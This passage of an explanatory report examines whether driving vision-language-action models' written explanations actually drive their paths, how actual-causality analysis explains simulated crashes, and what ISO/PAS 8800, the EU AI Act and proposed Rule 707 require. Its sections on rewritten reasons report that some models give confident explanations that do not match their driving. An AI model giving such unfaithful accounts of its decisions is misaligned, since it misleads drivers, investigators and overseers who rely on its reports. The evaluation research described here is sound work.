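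These distances are larger than the average gap between the two paths, because the paper's formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all 64 points. If a path shifted by the same amount everywhere, it would have moved 21.8/√64, or about 2.7 metres, in the first case and 0.5 metres in the second. A shift of 2.7 metres is still large and could put a car in the next lane.

A changed sentence might therefore serve as an alarm. It detected 65% of the deviations above the researchers' threshold and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. But the method needs a clean version of the same scene for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment in *Output Type Before Quality*. Among the quarter of disturbed cases with the largest path deviations, the stated explanation changed in only 48.4%.

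The link between sentence and path is also only a correlation, as Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge. If fog hides the car ahead, both outputs may change because the network no longer detects that car, even if neither output affects the other. In one clip, the instruction to keep a distance from the lead vehicle changed to "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention". The model's explanations were just as confident with a degraded image as with a clear one.

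The researchers also stopped the model from writing its sentence, and its average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This suggests that writing the sentence helps, but the benefit could come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words.

### Rewriting the reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the meaning of a model's stated reason affects the path it produces. The researchers replaced the reasons given by four driving models with altered ones, kept the images the same and had each model produce a new path. For example, they changed "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.

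Even a harmless change of wording can move the path slightly, so the researchers subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For scale, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift along the path in metres:

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
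| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

Rewriting the decision had no more effect on ORION than a paraphrase did, possibly because its planner receives a summary of the language model's internal state instead of the words. Removing AutoVLA's text affected it more than changing the text's meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5, the newer NVIDIA model, was the most sensitive to meaning, but a contrary decision moved its path only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. For Alpamayo-R1, replacing the sentence with a string of meaningless dots of the same length moved the path only 0.03 metres more than a paraphrase did, so merely having some text there may account for part of the benefit that Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured.

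An average shift of 0.64 metres could mean a small shift in every scene, or a shift of 6.4 metres in a tenth of them and none in the rest. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but that test used a single scene.

A weak response to a false reason isn't necessarily a fault. If someone changes the model's explanation to "the road is clear" while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should ignore it. An explanation could also correctly name the cause of a decision without influencing it, just as a speedometer reports a car's speed without changing it.

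Manalu and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models' unedited sentences matched their paths. AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. AutoVLA's text is thus a good guide to its direction, even though rewriting the text has a fairly small effect. Alpamayo-1.5's result may look worse than it is because many of its sentences describe a small nudge within a lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left can still end up to the right of where it started.

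In another test, the researchers used image-editing software to remove an object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, from the video. They did this for 425 combinations of model and object. The new sentences no longer mentioned the removed object, but the new path didn't always match the new sentence.

Models that drive better also don't seem to explain themselves better. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car, such as a green light that lets it proceed, and which didn't, such as a parked van that makes no difference to it. The correlation between a model's accuracy on these questions and its path error was −0.1, though 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. Alpamayo-1.5 had the fourth-best path error but got 36.9% of the questions right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model it was built on scored 70.6%,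 so training it to drive seems to have made its answers worse.

### Training on better reasons

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes getting the training sentences from a planner that follows written rules. The planner produces a path and a record of the constraints and safety checks that led to it. Software turns this record into text, so the sentences are faithful to the rule-based planner. But the network that learns from them may still reach the same path in some other way, as CW-Net may when it copies its original planner.

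The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) states what it plans to do, writes about what might happen, and uses that text to revise the plan. Its developers, at NVIDIA and two universities, report up to 17.6% better path accuracy and a 20.5% improvement in safety measures. But written reasoning can improve driving without accurately explaining it. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that this style of reasoning makes a model's decisions more cautious across the board, while its explanations become more varied. If the car slows down regardless of what the text says, the particular reason in the text didn't cause it to slow down.

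### Is a false reason worse than none?

Passengers can understand "slowing for the cyclist" without training, but not a heat map or a list of features. Engineers can also search sentences. If a fleet records a million of them, a search for "cyclist" might find 2,000 clips in seconds, and an engineer could look for those in which the other sensors detected no cyclist. The sentences don't have to be faithful to the model's reasoning for this, because the engineer watches the clips before drawing any conclusion. Priyadershi and Frtunikj make the stronger claim that people can question, audit and trust a model that states its reasons.

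A fluent explanation can make people trust a driving model when they shouldn't. In Motional's cyclist test, where only the backup system stopped the car, CW-Net's low score made the safety driver more careful. A language model trained on descriptions of ordinary driving might well have written "stopping for the cyclist", since there was a cyclist and the car was stopping. That would have been worse than no explanation, because it would have confirmed the driver's mistaken trust in the planner. Similarly, a crash investigator who reads a convincing explanation in the log may stop looking for other causes.

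A driving model's written explanation is most useful when someone checks it against other evidence, and most dangerous when a driver has to act on it immediately. A warning label doesn't remove this danger, because the driver still can't tell a true explanation from a false one by reading it.

### How to test a sentence

To test the explanation "slowing for the cyclist", an engineer can first remove the cyclist from the video. The car should no longer slow down, and the explanation should no longer mention a cyclist. She can then put the cyclist back and remove something of similar size that the explanation didn't mention, such as a parked scooter. The car should still slow down. If it doesn't, either the explanation left out part of the cause or the network is reacting to traces of the editing.

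One clip is weak evidence, so she needs to repeat this on many clips that she didn't choose for their good explanations. If removing the cyclist ends the braking in 180 of 200 clips, and removing the other object ends it in 10, then the cyclist made a difference in about 85% of clips after subtracting the effect of the editing itself. A company could publish this figure for each common reason, with the software version it applies to.

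Some of the 20 failures might be clips with a second good reason to brake, such as a red light. The engineer has to turn the light green before she repeats the test.

If the company also claims that the car acts on its written reasoning, she has to edit the sentence while keeping the video unchanged, as Manalu and colleagues did, and check whether the driving changes. A model that passes the video test and fails this one may still give accurate reports, but the company can't call the sentence a step in the decision.

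## Which explanation each person needs, and what the law requires

An engineer can spend a week editing clips to find out whether "slowing for the cyclist" is true. A safety driver at 40 miles per hour travels 18 metres every second, so she can't test an explanation before she acts on it. Six people who deal with vision models or risk scores ask different questions, and an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another:

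| Person | Question | Time available | What the explanation must be | What suits it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What does the network rely on, and what should I change? | Days or weeks | Specific enough to suggest an experiment | Heat maps, features and concept scores, which she then tests by editing the input |
| Safety driver | Should I take over now? | A second or two | Simple, and very rarely wrong | A plain alarm, or one or two concept scores |
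| Crash investigator | What would have prevented this crash? | Months | Faithful and causal | Logs from each stage, and reruns of altered scenes |
| Defendant | What counts against me, and how can I dispute it? | Days or weeks before a hearing | Contestable, in terms he can compare with the facts | A readable score; for a face match, the images, the other candidates and the error rates |
| Judge | How far can I rely on this output? | Minutes at a bail hearing, days at a trial | Candid about errors in cases like this one | Independent tests, and an expert whom both sides can question |
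| Regulator | Is this product safe, and did the last update change that? | Months or years | Comparable between companies and software versions | Crash rates for each version, and a safety argument with its evidence |

CW-Net's test figures suggest that three out of four "stopped vehicle" messages are wrong. The engineer can tolerate this because she can check each message against the video, but a driver would soon learn to ignore the messages, including the correct ones.

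Good average accuracy may satisfy the judge, but the defendant needs details he can check against the facts. He might find that the wrong age at first arrest was used, or that his scar doesn't appear in the footage. He may have to look for such details from jail, as Angela Lipps did.

### What would have prevented this crash?

Under what lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test, something caused a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. The test fails when another cause would have been enough to produce the same result. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Removing either match alone would not save the forest, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

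The theory of **actual causality** handles such cases by letting the analyst change other facts, or hold them fixed, while she tests the suspected cause. If she removes the second match, the fire depends on the first. The theory concerns one past event, whereas most statistical work on causes concerns general patterns, such as how much fog raises the crash rate.

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to simulated crashes of a car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. They reran the simulation with different combinations of obstacles removed. They didn't need to see inside the network.

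They made two changes to suit driving. They left out any obstacle that the car hadn't sensed before it crashed, since an unsensed obstacle couldn't have affected the steering. They also counted a crash into a different obstacle as a different event. In one example, the car still crashed after they removed an obstacle, but somewhere else, so the remaining obstacles didn't explain the original crash.

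Elimelech and colleagues looked for a sufficient explanation, a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A set is minimal if no part of it reproduces the crash alone. Trying every combination of ten obstacles takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. To save time, the researchers first removed obstacles at random and noted which removals changed the crash, then started their search with the obstacles that seemed to matter most. In tests on 32 crashes, the median number of runs fell from 1,152 to 399 on tracks with 15 obstacles, where the median explanation had three obstacles. On tracks with only six obstacles, the preparation took more runs than it saved, and the median rose from 64 to 237.

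A sufficient explanation is useful to an engineer who wants to reproduce a rare failure, but it doesn't answer the investigator's question. Removing one sufficient set may leave another in place, like the second match. In a follow-up from October, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, therefore added necessary explanations. If V is the set of all the obstacles, and crash(S) is 1 when the car has the same crash with only the obstacles in S on the track, then

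- a sufficient explanation is a minimal set S for which crash(S) = 1;
- a necessary explanation is a minimal set N for which crash(V without N) = 0.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both obstacles 1 and 3 does prevent it, so together they form a necessary explanation. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but that explanation is uninformative.

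The researchers also give each obstacle a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 get 1/2 each. An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation gets 0.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search on 1,500 crashes in two simulators. In every setting, it needed fewer runs on average than trying combinations in order of size. The average fell from 300 runs to 66 in one setting, but only from 340 to 324 in another. They then looked for the smallest change that would avoid the original crash, moving only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. In almost every setting, they found smaller changes than DeCaF, an existing method.

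By the paper's definition of "avoid", a car that misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 9 has avoided the original crash. An investigator would want to add the condition that the car doesn't crash at all.

The bigger limitation is that the switches control obstacles, such as pedestrians, while an investigator mostly wants to know which design choice or human act would have made a difference. The same definitions would work with switches for those choices, for example the discarded tracking history and the one-second pause in the Tempe crash. Twelve switches have a manageable 4,096 combinations, but the investigator would need the car's exact software and a simulator realistic enough to reproduce the crash. For a camera-based car, the simulator has to produce images that the network treats like real ones.

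A crash can have several correct explanations. One necessary explanation may involve the software, and another may involve a driver who wasn't watching. An analysis of actual causality can show that changing either one would have been enough to prevent the crash, but deciding who should have made the change is a question of law and policy.

### What safety standards ask of carmakers

Carmakers look for causes before a crash too. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how a fault can develop. A triggering condition, such as low sun, activates a weakness in the network and produces an error, such as a missed pedestrian. The error then spreads through the rest of the system until the car does something dangerous. The specification requires a safety analysis that identifies these errors and weaknesses. It also covers whether the training data are complete and representative,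 and lists explainability as a property relevant to safety.

The specification doesn't require a particular explanation method, so Priyadershi and colleagues tried to work out which methods could supply the right kind of evidence. They derived 19 criteria for seven stages of a car's development and use from ISO/PAS 8800, two other ISO standards and a University of York guide. They then scored six types of method on each criterion, giving 2 points for meeting it, 1 for partly meeting it and 0 for failing.

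One criterion for identifying hazards is a directed chain from the condition to the dangerous behaviour. SHAP scores 0 because it produces a ranked list of features, and a list doesn't show what led to what. A structural causal model scores 2. This is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Over the four criteria for this stage, the causal model gets 8 out of 8 and the best non-causal method gets 3, so the gap is

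(8 − 3)/8 = 62.5%.

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at the three stages where the gap is at least 30%: identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. Other methods score at least as well at the other four stages, which include testing and monitoring on the road. In two earlier surveys of explanation methods for self-driving cars, the researchers found no structural causal models in use at any stage.

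The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, did the scoring themselves. They assumed that "cause" in the standards means what would happen if someone intervened, and they acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome, get only partial credit for the causal chain because they show one path at a time. One path may be enough for an investigator explaining a single crash.

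A method can also produce the right type of output and still be wrong. When the researchers fitted a causal model to data from an NVIDIA driving model, the causal model linked only three of seven kinds of image disturbance to changes in the car's path, although a simple comparison of clean and altered clips showed an effect for all seven. In one clip, altered brightness had changed the path, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause. In a broader test, the researchers tried to identify the disturbance from its later effects. They were right 30.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8%.

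ISO specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN vehicle regulations have more force, because European countries, Japan and many others use them to approve cars for sale. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping. It requires the car to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator can use this record to learn whether the driver or the system was in control, but not why the system took the path it did.

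In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle rules, which planned to vote on it in June. The draft centres on a safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe), together with audits, tests and reports from cars in use.

### Disclosing, explaining and proving reliability

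People often use "transparency" for three different legal duties. For a face match, they would be:

- to disclose, which means handing over facts such as the name of the software, the original image and the other candidates;
- to explain, which means giving reasons for this particular result in terms that the person can follow;
- to prove reliability, which means showing how often the software is wrong on images like this one.

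A police force can fulfil any of these duties without fulfilling the others. It could disclose the complete network, and still nobody could use it to explain the match. It could also prove that the software is accurate without knowing how it works, and a vendor could perfectly explain a scoring rule that is bad.

*State v. Arteaga* mainly concerned disclosure, while requiring the glass box that Rudin and Garrett want would create a duty to explain. In Canada, Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed that anyone who offers AI-generated evidence in a civil case must disclose the system, its training methods and any prompts. A judge would still assess the evidence's reliability separately. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes the proposal, which was awaiting the attorney general's approval in November.

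### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, places most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count. They include:

- remote biometric identification, which covers searching a database for a face from a security camera;
- law enforcement tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend or reoffend;
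- tools that help a judicial authority to research facts and law or to apply the law to a case.

A score like COMPAS would probably fall under the second or third entry. The Act also bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, which would probably rule out Wu and Zhang's "criminality" classifier.

Article 13 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. The company must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. This is mostly a duty to disclose, and the information goes to the police force or court that uses the system, not to the defendant.

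Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Before anyone acts on a biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although EU or national law can waive this for police where it would be disproportionate. The check is weaker if both people only compare the same two faces, since a lookalike may fool them both. Article 26 forbids police to make a decision that legally harms someone based solely on such a match from recorded footage. The judge in Kentucky held something similar in Osorio's case.

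Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right has exceptions, and other laws can restrict it.

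In Europe, a defendant like Loomis could therefore ask how much his score had counted towards his sentence, though it is less clear that he could obtain the weights used to calculate it. A suspect like Dillon might learn that software had suggested him and an officer had confirmed the match. That would help him find the weak point in the investigation, but Article 86 doesn't clearly require an explanation of how the network compared the faces, and such an explanation may be impossible to give.

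These duties are not yet fully in force. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2, 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so a defendant probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

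The Act handles cars separately because they already need approval under EU vehicle law. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. Article 86 doesn't cover cars either, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A cyclist injured by a self-driving car in Europe therefore has no right under the Act to an explanation of why the car didn't brake.

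### Proposed Rule 707

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but federal courts already have a reliability test for expert testimony. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A party might escape this test by offering a computer's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

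Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to such output. The committee chaired by Furman, a federal judge, revised the proposal in May 2026. Under the new version, a party would have to notify the other side in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate.

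The draft note to the rule deals directly with black boxes. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should in most cases find that the party hasn't proved it reliable. But the party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by presenting studies that show few errors. Interpretability would thus be one way to prove reliability, and testing would be another. (The note attributes the problem to machines that can "program" themselves, which is a poor description of training.)

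For face matching, the outcome would depend on which error rate the judge accepted, since a rate that seems tiny for a single comparison can still produce several innocent candidates in a large gallery. According to the note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case. A good result on mug shots would therefore be weak evidence for a match from a blurred security image. They should also ask whether the output can be reproduced, whether independent evaluators have examined the system, and whether the other side has access to it.

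Lawyers disagree about whether courts need the rule. According to Furman, some commentators saw no problem to address yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that some feared the original version, which covered all "machine-generated" evidence, would make it harder to use ordinary location data and surveillance footage. Others worried about the cost of experts. A poor defendant who wants to use AI evidence could have to pay for an expert, though the rule would also make prosecutors pay for theirs.

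The revised version applies only to artificial intelligence, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales arguably fits this definition. At a meeting in Boston on October 15, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI output from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

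Rule 707 is not in force, and it may never be. The committee took public comments on the original version until February 2026, then decided in May not to advance it. The revised version would need a new comment period. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. In November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project on AI rules.

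Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not cover most of the decisions that have caused trouble. The Federal Rules of Evidence bind federal courts, and states, which handle most criminal cases, have their own. Even in federal court, only the rules on privilege apply to arrest warrants, bail and sentencing. A federal prosecutor might have to prove that a face match was reliable before a jury heard about it, but an officer could still use the same match to apply for a warrant, and a judge could consider a secret risk score at sentencing.
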